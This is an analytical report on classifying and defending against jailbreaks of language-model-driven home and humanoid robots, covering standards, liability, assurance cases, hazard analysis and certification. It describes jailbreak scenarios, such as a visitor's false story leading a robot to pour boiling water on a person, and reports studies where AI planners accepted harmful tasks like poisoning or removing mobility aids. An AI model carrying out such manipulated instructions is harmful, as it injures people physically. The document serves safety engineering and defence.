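The case for treating a jailbreak as misuse is that people predictably do it, with almost no effort, through the channel the maker gave them. The owner, the child and the carer don't want to injure anyone, and people like them probably far outnumber malicious visitors. The risk assessment already covers them, and adding the visitor would require little extra analysis because the robot's movements and the possible injuries are the same.

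Treating jailbreaks as a safety matter can also lead the maker to consider them earlier. ISO/TR 22100-4, ISO's 2018 technical report on security for machine makers, recommends completing the safety risk assessment before considering IT security. The security assessment then looks for weaknesses in a design that already has its guards and other protective measures. A maker that treats jailbreaks only as a security matter may not consider them until after it has chosen the robot's sensors, when adding one to detect a person under the kettle would be expensive.

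The same report contains the most direct objection from a standards body. ISO writes that "intentional abuse falls outside the scope of ISO 12100", although it considers such threats reasonable for machine makers to think about. In the body of the report, ISO adds that IT attacks from outside do not count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, on the legal ground that sabotage and spying are criminal acts and therefore outside current safety legislation.

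This objection is weaker than it first appears, because a technical report gives guidance and cannot change the definition in ISO 12100, which does not mention intent. ISO also had break-ins in mind and gave examples such as a criminal who remotely raises a machine's speed to a dangerous level. The legal reason will no longer hold in the EU once the Machinery Regulation applies.

A more serious worry is that the maker would be held responsible for every crime people commit with its product. We don't generally expect a company that sells kitchen knives to pay for stabbings, even though it can foresee them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes protecting developers of the most advanced AI models from tort claims, which are private claims for compensation, when a user's misuse causes the harm, as an incentive to join a private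 system of oversight. Without some limit of this kind, a cautious company might make its robot refuse so many requests that it became useless, or might not sell one at all.

The dispute over the stolen cars suggests where a limit could lie. In 2023, attorneys general from 18 states asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, for a recall because many Hyundais and Kias had no immobiliser to stop the engine from starting without the right key. Top Class Actions (2023) reports that the agency refused because federal rules did not require immobilisers and it did not consider criminals' actions when deciding on recalls. Asia Business Daily's *'Does Not Meet Recall Criteria' Conclusion* quotes the agency's example of a thief who breaks the steering column and removes the ignition lock.

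State authorities took the opposite view. In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia settled with 36 attorneys general and agreed to fit immobilisers or equivalent technology to future vehicles. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) calls the missing technology "industry-standard" and treats its absence as the companies' own security failure. The Minnesota Attorney General (2025) also says that its absence created the conditions for thefts, some of which led to deaths. Owners who received an earlier software fix, which Minnesota considered inadequate, can now get a hardware fix too.

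Although a settlement does not establish what the law requires, the states objected only that the carmakers had left out a practicable measure that competitors already used, not that carmakers are responsible for everything criminals do with cars. Kitchen knives have no equivalent measure, because a knife sharp enough to cut food can also injure people, whereas a check on what is under the spout might be practicable for the home robot.

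Even the proposal to protect AI developers would keep their duties under consumer-protection law and other statutes. A legislature could therefore shield a robot's maker from private claims and still require it to assess the risk from malicious orders before selling the robot.

### The case for attack

The argument for calling a jailbreak an attack is based on the speaker's intention. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose that AI safety should deal with unintended harm and AI security with deliberate attempts to subvert a system. They list the jailbreaking of chatbots under security.

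They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line might change a few characters, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs, he knows something has changed. The checksum does not stop Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve doesn't have. Measures against accidents can fail completely against an opponent who knows about them and adapts.

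The same is true of a robot's refusals. A maker could collect thousands of careless instructions, confirm that the planner handles them safely, and still learn little about how it responds to someone who rewords a request until it works. ISO/TR 22100-4 describes machine safety as a rather static field and security as a moving target. Machine makers do most of their risk reduction before the first sale, whereas security work continues throughout the machine's life. On this point, the case for treating a jailbreak as an attack is strong, because a one-time risk assessment will not keep up with people who publish new jailbreaks every month.

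Existing definitions of an attack do not fit a jailbreak well. ISO/TR 22100-4 defines an attack as an "attempt to gain unauthorized access to system services, resources, or information", but the visitor does not need unauthorised access, since the owner lets guests talk to the robot. ISO took this definition from an American government glossary and deleted the last part, which also included attempts to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. The full version would have fitted a jailbreak better. The same report defines IT security more broadly, to include protection against the "misdirection" of a system's services, a term that describes the visitor's actions well.

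In the same report, ISO considers a machine with no direct or indirect interface to external IT systems not to be vulnerable to IT attacks. This fits spoken attacks even less well. A home robot that runs its planner on its own computer and never connects to a network would count as not vulnerable, although anyone in the room could still jailbreak it.

Classifying by intention, like a test of lawfulness, separates cases that need the same protection. Lin and colleagues' scheme would treat the same order as a safety problem if it came from the child and a security problem if it came from the visitor. Alice's secret key would not help in either case, because nobody alters the message on its way to the robot.

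Lin and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that misuse often lies where safety and security overlap, and that a system which is too trusting because of badly aligned objectives has a safety weakness that attackers can exploit. On that account, the visitor attacks the robot, but the attack works because of a flaw that safety engineers should have reduced. The overlap also appears in jailbreak testing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cites an earlier version called AILuminate Security, by the AI Safety Working Group of MLCommons, an industry consortium.

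Assigning jailbreaks to the security field may also mean that fewer people work on them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while cybersecurity and standards received less attention.

### The case for defect

On one view, a jailbreak is a defect because a control system that obeys a harmful instruction is badly designed, whoever gives it. If one sentence can make a robot pour boiling water over a person, the robot's safety depends on everybody in the room being honest, careful and well-meaning. Engineers would not accept a press that was safe only as long as nobody wanted to hurt the operator.

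Barez comes close to this position. He argues that a robot should not rely on a chatbot's logic to decide whether it can safely swing a heavy arm near somebody's face. He wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the arms cannot enter. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a *Science Robotics* paper in which Barez and other researchers call for clearer rules for the models, safety checks at several stages and training on data about safety. One of them, Hamed Hassani, says that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end".

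Recent tests support them by showing that some robots hardly need a jailbreak. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that researchers asked for five deliberately hazardous tasks across 300 trials and recorded only 22 explicit refusals. Twenty of these came from one model refusing one task. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the problem was not confined to old or weak systems. The lack of a refusal does not show that the arm completed the task, but it does show that a maker cannot rely on the planner to refuse.

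BT6's analysis of the Go2 robot dog suggests a more basic design problem. According to Antipov, the team found a skill named "attack_people" in the firmware and a separate command that switches off obstacle avoidance. A maker that ships such functions can hardly blame their use entirely on the person who asks for them. Removing a dangerous skill is also much more reliable than training a model never to select it.

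EU liability law gives the argument some support. Under the Product Liability Directive, whether a product is defective depends on the safety the public is entitled to expect. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a handbook that forbids role-play would not be enough. A voice-control service can count as a component of the product. The European Union also states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, and that a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective.

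*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, asks whether the fault should lie with the person who gave the latest instruction, the software developer or the original manufacturer. Barez asks much the same and notes that nobody has tested the existing laws in such situations. The Directive partly answers the question by treating the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer too, so an injured person may be able to claim against both the planner's developer and the robot's maker. The injured person would still have to show that a product was defective.

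The best objection to this position is that if every successful jailbreak revealed a defect, nearly every robot with a language-model planner would be defective, and the label would not distinguish careful designs from careless ones. A harmful sentence is also hard to define, since "pour it there" can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is under the spout. A maker that tried to block every such sentence could end up with a robot that refuses most ordinary requests, as the robot with the strictest check did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

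Product liability law does not require a perfect design either. *Operational Agency* explains that the American risk-utility test protects designs whose benefits outweigh their foreseeable risks. A European court might also find that the public is not entitled to expect a robot to withstand every determined attempt to deceive it. NHTSA refused to treat the missing immobilisers as a safety defect even though the thefts were widespread and well known.

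These are good reasons to reject a standard under which no jailbreak may ever succeed, but they do not rule out a narrower standard for particular injuries. A court or an assessor could ask whether a practicable check would have stopped the home robot from pouring hot liquid over a person, and whether similar robots already used one. Whether the robot was defective might then depend on whether it had a sound check, rather than on how often its planner refused harmful requests or was persuaded to write dangerous plans.

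### Which label should come first

The visitor's order can be misuse, attack and defect at once, so a maker does not have to choose one label for every purpose. Misuse describes how people behave, attack describes an opponent who adapts, and defect is a judgement about the robot.

The order in which the maker uses these three categories matters more. If it starts by sorting speakers into innocent and malicious, its safety and security teams may each leave the visitor to the other. Waiting to see whether a court finds a defect would be worse, because somebody would already have been hurt. Treating jailbreaks as foreseeable misuse from the start takes some extra analysis, but it means the maker considers the hazard during design, while it can still change the hardware. Security specialists can then try to defeat the protective measures and keep testing them after the sale.

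The risk assessment for the kettle would need one entry, "hot liquid poured over a person". Its possible causes would include the child's dare, the carer's lie, the visitor's story, a misleading sign, a hidden trigger word and a worn gripper.

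## How an assurance case could cover jailbreaks

A risk assessment that lists "hot liquid poured over a person" shows that the home robot's maker has considered the hazard, but not that the protective measures work against every listed cause, from a worn gripper to the visitor's story about a play. Makers of safety-critical systems often use an assurance case to argue that their protective measures work.

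### Claims, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a product will do what it should for a particular use in a "defined environment". An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) takes the definition of an assurance case from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such cases. The person writing the case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) dates the modern form to the late 1990s.

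For example, the maker might claim that the home robot cannot press hard enough to injure anyone. That depends on three narrower claims: the force limit has the right value, the safety controller enforces it reliably, and nothing else in the robot can change it. Injury data could support the first claim, the controller's performance level could support the second, and a security test could support the third. A reader would notice missing evidence more easily in this structure than in a pile of test reports.

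A reader needs both the argument and the evidence to judge an assurance case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that the self-driving company Aurora has published its argument without the supporting evidence. Outsiders can therefore follow the company's reasoning but cannot check its claims.

The words "defined environment" also leave a loophole. A maker could define the environment as a home where everyone gives well-meant instructions, and then write a sound case without considering jailbreaks.

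### How UL 4600 uses a safety case

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) says the latest change added driverless trucks. The standard does not cover the home robot, but UL's *Intent and key principles* anticipates product standards that adapt it to specialised applications. A robot maker could use UL 4600's method now.

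UL 4600 requires some specific documents, such as a log of hazards, but no particular design. Each clause sets a requirement and then lists prompts, which are topics for the developer to consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, as saying "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". The standard is meant to make the developer assemble a complete argument.

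UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse" and physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448, which excludes feature abuse. UL requires a security plan and lists some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles, but otherwise leaves out the details of information security.

If a passenger persuades a driverless taxi to drive onto the pavement, the maker could class this as abuse and deal with it in the safety case, or as information security and mention it only in the plan. Abuse fits better, because the passenger has not broken into anything or altered any data. UL treats its lists of prompts as incomplete and expects design teams to add to them, so the lack of a prompt about jailbreaks would be a weak reason to leave them out of the safety case.

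UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" in terms of the safety case itself, so whoever writes the case has to say what safe means and then show that the vehicle meets that definition. This flexibility suits new technology, but it also lets a maker choose a definition that its product already meets.

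An assessor therefore has to examine the definition as well as the evidence. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the assessor must be independent but may work for the company being assessed. That company need not show its safety case to anyone outside. The Robot Report notes that UL itself states that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

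### An argument for the home robot

The maker's top claim could be that no instruction, whoever gives it, leads the robot to cause unacceptable harm. The words "whoever gives it" prevent the maker from limiting the claim to well-meaning users. "Instruction" would include speech, a sign, a recorded voice and a message typed into an app.

The maker also has to define "unacceptable harm". The term clearly covers serious burns, stab wounds and poisoning, but not a chipped cup. The definition should also include harm the robot causes by stopping or refusing to move. Koopman and Widen describe driverless taxis in San Francisco that stopped when they could not continue safely and got in the way of emergency crews. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of interference of various kinds. A home robot that freezes in a doorway during a fire could do similar harm.

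Four supporting claims could stand under the top claim:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | How much it can support |
|---|---|---|
| A safety controller enforces physical limits that the planner cannot change | Reliability calculations, fault tests, attempts to change the limits from the planner's computer | Most of the case for collisions and crushing, but only the hazards the controller can measure |
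| The robot accepts only permitted combinations of skill, object and place | Review of the rules, tests with harmful plans, trials of the robot's vision in real homes | Much of the case for known hazards such as pouring, as far as the sensors are reliable |
| Plan checks and refusals stop most other harmful requests | Repeated attempts to jailbreak the exact version on sale | A reduction in how often harm occurs, but not the prevention of severe injuries by itself |
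| The maker finds and fixes new weaknesses quickly | Exercises, response times, records of installed updates | Continued confidence after the sale, but no protection for the first person injured |

**Physical limits.** Engineers already know how to produce this evidence. If the force limit reaches performance level d, it fails dangerously between once every ten million hours and once every million hours. A fleet of 100,000 robots, each running two hours a day, would have roughly 7 to 73 such failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because a person also has to be in the way at the time.

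The maker has to show separately that the planner cannot change the limit. A convincing test would give security specialists full control of the planner's computer and ask them to raise the limit from there. If they failed after a serious attempt, the maker would have good grounds to expect that nothing a user could say to the planner would raise the limit.

None of this would protect the man under the kettle, because the existing controller measures only speed and force. The maker could add a rule that the arm may tilt a hot container only over a fixed tray that detects by weight that a cup is in place. The tray would not have to recognise people or interpret a scene, so engineers could assess its reliability by the usual methods. The robot could no longer pour at the dining table, and the rule would have to cover full cups as well as kettles.

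An ordinary program between the planner and the motors could reject any action outside a list of permitted combinations of skill, object and place. Testers could check this program without jailbreaking the planner. They would write a harmful plan themselves, send it straight to the program and see whether the robot moved. A new jailbreak would not make the test outdated, because the test already assumes that the planner has produced the worst plan it can.

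The program still depends on the robot's vision. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart that used a neural network to detect cars and people. When researchers in a laboratory showed the network a panel with a car printed on it, the network often labelled the panel a bed. It also mistook test equipment for a fridge. A fully virtual test had not revealed the low detection rate.

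The printed panel had a large white border, which may explain the error. But the home robot will also encounter scenes unlike its training images, such as a man sleeping under a pile of coats. Evidence from a simulated living room would be too weak to support a claim that the robot always detects him.

Fixed rules can also miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions, such as serving coffee in a cup that held bleach. The maker therefore needs a hazard analysis that considers sequences of actions, and a rule that keeps cleaning products away from anything used for food.

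Plan checks and refusals have to deal with harms that are hard to describe in a fixed rule. For example, moving a walking frame into a corner is helpful if its owner asks for more space, but cruel if somebody else wants to stop the owner from leaving. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) found that all four chatbots tested accepted an instruction to take people's mobility aids away without permission.

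The evidence for this branch is weak because the best-balanced check in Wang and colleagues' comparison still let through about a fifth of attacks. A maker should not rely on it alone to prevent a death or serious injury. If no physical limit or fixed rule can cover a severe harm, such as giving someone the wrong medicine, the maker may have to leave out the task that could cause it until better evidence exists.

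The maker could test how it responds to jailbreaks found after the sale by having an outsider report a new one without warning the staff who handle such reports. It would record how long they took to reproduce the problem, disable the affected skill and update the robots, and how many robots never received the update because they were offline. Incident logs would need to include the instruction, the plan and the checks that approved it.

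Any update can also weaken the assurance case, so the maker has to repeat the relevant tests after each one, except tests of physical limits that the update cannot affect.

### Failure rates and repeated attempts

The four branches do not combine into one number, because a performance level describes how often a safety function fails, and a jailbreak is not a random failure.

Suppose one jailbreak attempt in 100 succeeds, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

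| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A bored teenager could make 100 jailbreak attempts in an afternoon. To keep the chance that any of them succeeds to 1%, the maker would have to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about one in 10,000.

The independence of attempts is only a convenient assumption. If a robot always responds to the same sentence in the same way, repeating a failed attempt achieves nothing, and the true figure is lower. But people learn from each refusal and change their wording, which raises it, and a published jailbreak may work at the first attempt.

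The maker could try to convert the result into failures per hour. If each household made one harmful attempt a year, and each robot ran for 730 hours a year, a 1% success rate would give about 14 successful jailbreaks per million hours. The upper limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours. This comparison is less precise than it looks, because the jailbreak figure depends on people's behaviour as much as on the robot. If each household made 100 attempts a year, the figure would be 100 times higher.

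Azeem and colleagues cite a similar criticism by the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, who objects to applying methods designed for random hardware failures to complex AI systems. Khlaaf recommends assessing the whole system in a defined setting. For the home robot, this would mean asking whether anyone can get it to pour boiling water over a person, regardless of how often its planner refuses.

Multiplying the success rates of several checks is also risky because it assumes that their errors are independent. If the planner and a plan checker each miss one harmful request in ten, they would together miss one in 100 only under that assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that some inputs are difficult for several programs, so their failures coincide. An attacker would look for those inputs. The maker should therefore test the checks together and count how often harmful requests get past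 all of them.

### What a clean test result supports

Suppose the maker tries 300 jailbreaks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time. The maker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, for attempts drawn independently from the same kind of source.

That evidence is useful but limited, because at a rate just under 1%, somebody who made 100 such attempts would still have up to a 63% chance of at least one success. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the maker would need about 30,000 clean attempts. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years on one robot. Engineers avoid such long tests for conventional safety functions by calculating reliability from components whose behaviour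 they understand, but no comparable method exists for a language model.

The statistical result also applies only to attempts like those in the test. It doesn't cover a new technique, another language or a conversation that builds up over several days. If developers used the same 300 attempts to improve the planner, a clean result may show little more than that the planner now resists those attempts. Keeping part of the test secret helps, as does asking new testers to invent attacks against the finished robot.

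A fixed test set is still useful because it can reveal whether an update has brought back an old weakness, and it lets a maker compare two versions of the planner. A single failure may be more informative than hundreds of passes, because it proves the harmful act is possible. In the assurance case, the maker should report the number of attempts, the testers' skills, the time they had and the exact software version, so readers can judge how hard the testers tried.

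### Analysing hazards and threats together

An assurance case covers only the hazards its author has identified. One method for finding them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. STPA-Sec extends it to deliberate interference. For the home robot, an analyst would work through four steps:

1. Define the loss to prevent, such as a serious burn, and the hazard that could lead to it, such as hot liquid above a person.
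2. Draw who or what controls the robot, from the people in the room to the planner, the motion controller and the arm, including the information that comes back from the sensors.
3. List the commands that could be dangerous. The robot might pour when somebody is underneath, fail to stop when told to, tip the kettle before the cup is in place, or go on pouring after the cup is full.
4. Find out how each could happen. STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes at this point.

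The robot might pour the kettle over the man because its vision system misidentified him as a heap of blankets, or because the visitor said that the man was an actor and the kettle was empty. In both cases, the planner's model of the room is wrong. The method suits jailbreaks well because the analyst can find the dangerous command before deciding whether anyone is malicious. Leveson (2020) goes further and proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security.

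Trials give some support to these methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), 21 students applied STPA and two older techniques to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. The experiment did not test the security extension.

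*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) compared the combination of STPA and STPA-Sec with two other methods for analysing safety and security together, FMVEA and CHASSIS. FMVEA extends the usual analysis of component failures to include vulnerabilities, while CHASSIS models how people use and misuse a system. Both CHASSIS and the combination of STPA and STPA-Sec could take longer than FMVEA, but they helped the analysts find more hazards.

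The order of the safety and security analyses may also matter. In another study of an autonomous boat, *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* reports that analysts found more safety risks when they did the security analysis first. ISO/TR 22100-4 recommends doing the safety analysis first for machinery. One study of one boat is not enough to overturn that advice, but a robot maker could reasonably review its hazard analysis again after studying the threats.

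STPA-Sec also has gaps. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) warns that STPA-Sec can overlook security problems that do not affect safety, such as stolen camera footage. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) notes that CHASSIS considers misusers as well as attackers, which would be useful for a robot whose users may be both. There is little evidence for choosing between the methods. Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*, found only a few studies that had compared combined methods in practice.

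A team that already has a safety case can add security to it instead of starting again. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safety case is incomplete and unconvincing unless it considers security. In their seven-step process for "security-informed" safety, analysts set the scope, choose the threats to consider, resolve conflicts between safety and security policies, and make an initial risk assessment. They then develop specific attack scenarios, rank them and review the defences.

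The step on conflicting policies would be especially useful for the home robot, because anyone should be able to stop it but only certain people should be able to give it other orders.

The researchers tried the first risk assessment on the golf cart using a Hazops, in which a team goes through each connection in a system and asks what would happen if its data were missing, late or wrong. They added malicious acts to the possible causes and assumed a skilled attacker who could buy a vehicle and practise on it. From this, they identified extra alarms and monitoring for the machine-learning components.

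This was a small trial on a research vehicle, and it focused on attackers who could modify a component's inputs or outputs. A visitor who talks to the home robot modifies neither, so the team would have to add a question about unaltered signals with misleading content, such as "what if the instruction arrives intact but the story in it is false?"

### Standards now in progress

The main international project on humanoid robots is ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have legs or wheels. According to ISO's original proposal, existing standards for industrial robots did not address mobility, and ISO 13482 did not address industrial sites.

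ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. DIN lists a European version that began in January. In *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, so the standard would be finished in about mid-2028.

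In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, though the article relies partly on a company that sells data services to robot makers.

The draft's scope includes "specified conditions of misuse" that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, the same wording as in ISO 10218. The draft excludes robots in homes and hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A committee could easily count boiling water as a dangerous load too. The standard may therefore do little about a jailbroken humanoid that harms somebody with what it carries, even in a factory.

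Cutting the power stops an ordinary arm, but it can make a humanoid lose its balance and fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. For the assurance case, the maker therefore also needs evidence that the robot can reach a safe position after its plan is interrupted, perhaps by putting down its load and kneeling.

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that existing standards also overlook untrained users and a robot's emotional influence on people. An IEEE study group has looked at how to classify humanoids, measure their stability and make their contact with people safer. These subjects matter for a home robot, but classifying it or measuring its balance will not show whether a visitor can persuade it to pour.

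Two other documents are closer to the home robot and its planner. UL 3300 covers service, communication, education and entertainment robots, including some for consumers. ISO/IEC TS 22440 concerns functional safety and AI. It could help a maker use a neural network to detect a person under the kettle, because that network would be part of a safety function. A planner that only requests actions has a different role, and the maker would still have to show what happens when it requests a wrong action.

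### Changing the definition or adding an annex

The simplest reform would be for ISO to widen the definition of foreseeable misuse to include deliberate instructions that the machine itself would carry out, whatever the speaker's purpose. That wording would cover the visitor and the owner without making a kettle manufacturer responsible for someone who throws boiling water.

Widening the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse in ISO 12100 would affect many kinds of machinery at once, but it would be hard to get agreement on. The current draft instead narrows the definition by excluding illegal misuse. Manufacturers could object that courts would treat the wider wording as a reason to hold them liable for their customers' crimes, even if it only required them to assess the risk. A wider definition would also leave each manufacturer to decide what evidence is good enough.

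A security annex in a robot standard could be more practical, because a committee could add it without reopening a definition that applies to every machine. The annex could give examples of jailbreaks, list who might attempt them and explain how to test the robot's response. EN 50742 shows that standards writers can connect safety and security in machinery, though it concentrates on corruption.

The annex would be weak if it were only informative, because a manufacturer could ignore it and still claim to follow the standard. If it were mandatory, its list of attacks might be out of date before publication, and small manufacturers would have to pay for specialists they do not employ. Calling it a security annex might encourage safety engineers to leave the problem to the security team, so the annex should require both teams to agree on the hazards and who deals with each.

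### Testing before certification

Azeem and colleagues at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham want stronger outside scrutiny. Statements from King's College London and from Lindahl (2025) at Carnegie Mellon call for independent safety certification comparable to that in aviation or medicine. UL 4600's in-house assessor would probably not satisfy them.

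Their safety tests gave four chatbots from December 2023 a description of a robot and a list of tasks. The 31 harmful tasks included theft, blackmail and taking away mobility aids. The chatbots rated how difficult each task was and, in a second version of the test, whether it was acceptable. A few of the tasks were impossible to do properly, such as picking out criminals by their appearance. The researchers counted these failures:

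| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| CoPilot | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

The chatbots recognised harmful labels more readily than harmful actions. All four rejected "sexual predation", for example, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Nobody had to invent a story to get past a refusal. Asking the chatbots to consider acceptability reduced their errors from roughly a fifth of tasks to an eighth, so a small change in the maker's standing instructions could affect the result of a certification test.

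The study is good evidence that developers should not assume a chatbot will refuse harmful work. It is weaker evidence of how often a robot would injure somebody, because the safety tests used written prompts without a physical robot and ran each version only once. The models are also three years old. Counting a "feasible" rating as approval is debatable, since a chatbot can correctly judge that poisoning is possible and still refuse to help. The acceptability ratings are stronger evidence.

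Azeem and colleagues consider a system unsafe after any failure until its developers find and fix the cause. They compare this to a critical part failing in an aircraft's first tests. They add that a system with no failures would not necessarily be safe in use. Both points are sensible for a screening test, but a certification scheme that required a planner never to accept a harmful request might not approve any useful planner.

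A workable scheme could set different limits for different outcomes. For example, testers could accept an occasional dangerous plan from the planner, but refuse certification if they got the complete robot to pour boiling water over a dummy. The testers would need enough time to adapt their attacks, access to the robot's design and freedom to report failures. The certificate would have to name the software version and the kinds of update that require another test.

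Outside testing would cost money and delay sales, and frequent updates would make both problems worse. Companies might choose lenient testers or train their planners on leaked tests. Publishing every successful attack could put owners at risk, but the certificate would be hard to check if all the attacks were secret. A certifier could immediately publish the type of weakness and the result, and withhold the exact wording of the attack until most robots had received a fix.

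### Treating the planner as untrusted

A standard could instead require makers to assume that the planner may issue any command available to it, and to design the rest of the robot to prevent severe injury even then. Machine designers already rely on separate safety functions when ordinary controls fail, so this would extend a familiar principle to planners that people can jailbreak.

This would avoid most of the argument about intent, because the same physical limit or fixed rule would apply whatever led to the request. An assessor could send a harmful request directly to the robot's other software without knowing any jailbreaks. The maker could update the planner often without repeating all the evidence about the most serious hazards.

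The main drawback is that the robot can do less. A robot that can pour only over a special tray is less convenient than one that can pour anywhere, and extra sensors raise the price. Rules that are too strict would stop the robot needlessly and tempt owners to disable them. Models that turn camera images directly into motor commands would also be harder to fit into this scheme because they may not produce a readable plan to check, although a separate controller could still limit the robot's movements.

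Some harms would remain, because no simple sensor can tell whether the person asking a robot to move a walking frame is helping or abusing the frame's owner. The maker would still need plan checks, adversarial testing and a quick response to incidents to deal with these harms. But if a standard treated the planner as untrusted, preventing the most severe injuries would not depend on the weakest evidence in the assurance case. This is the best starting point of the four reforms, and it would give outside testers the clear task of taking control of the planner's output and trying to make the robot hurt someone.
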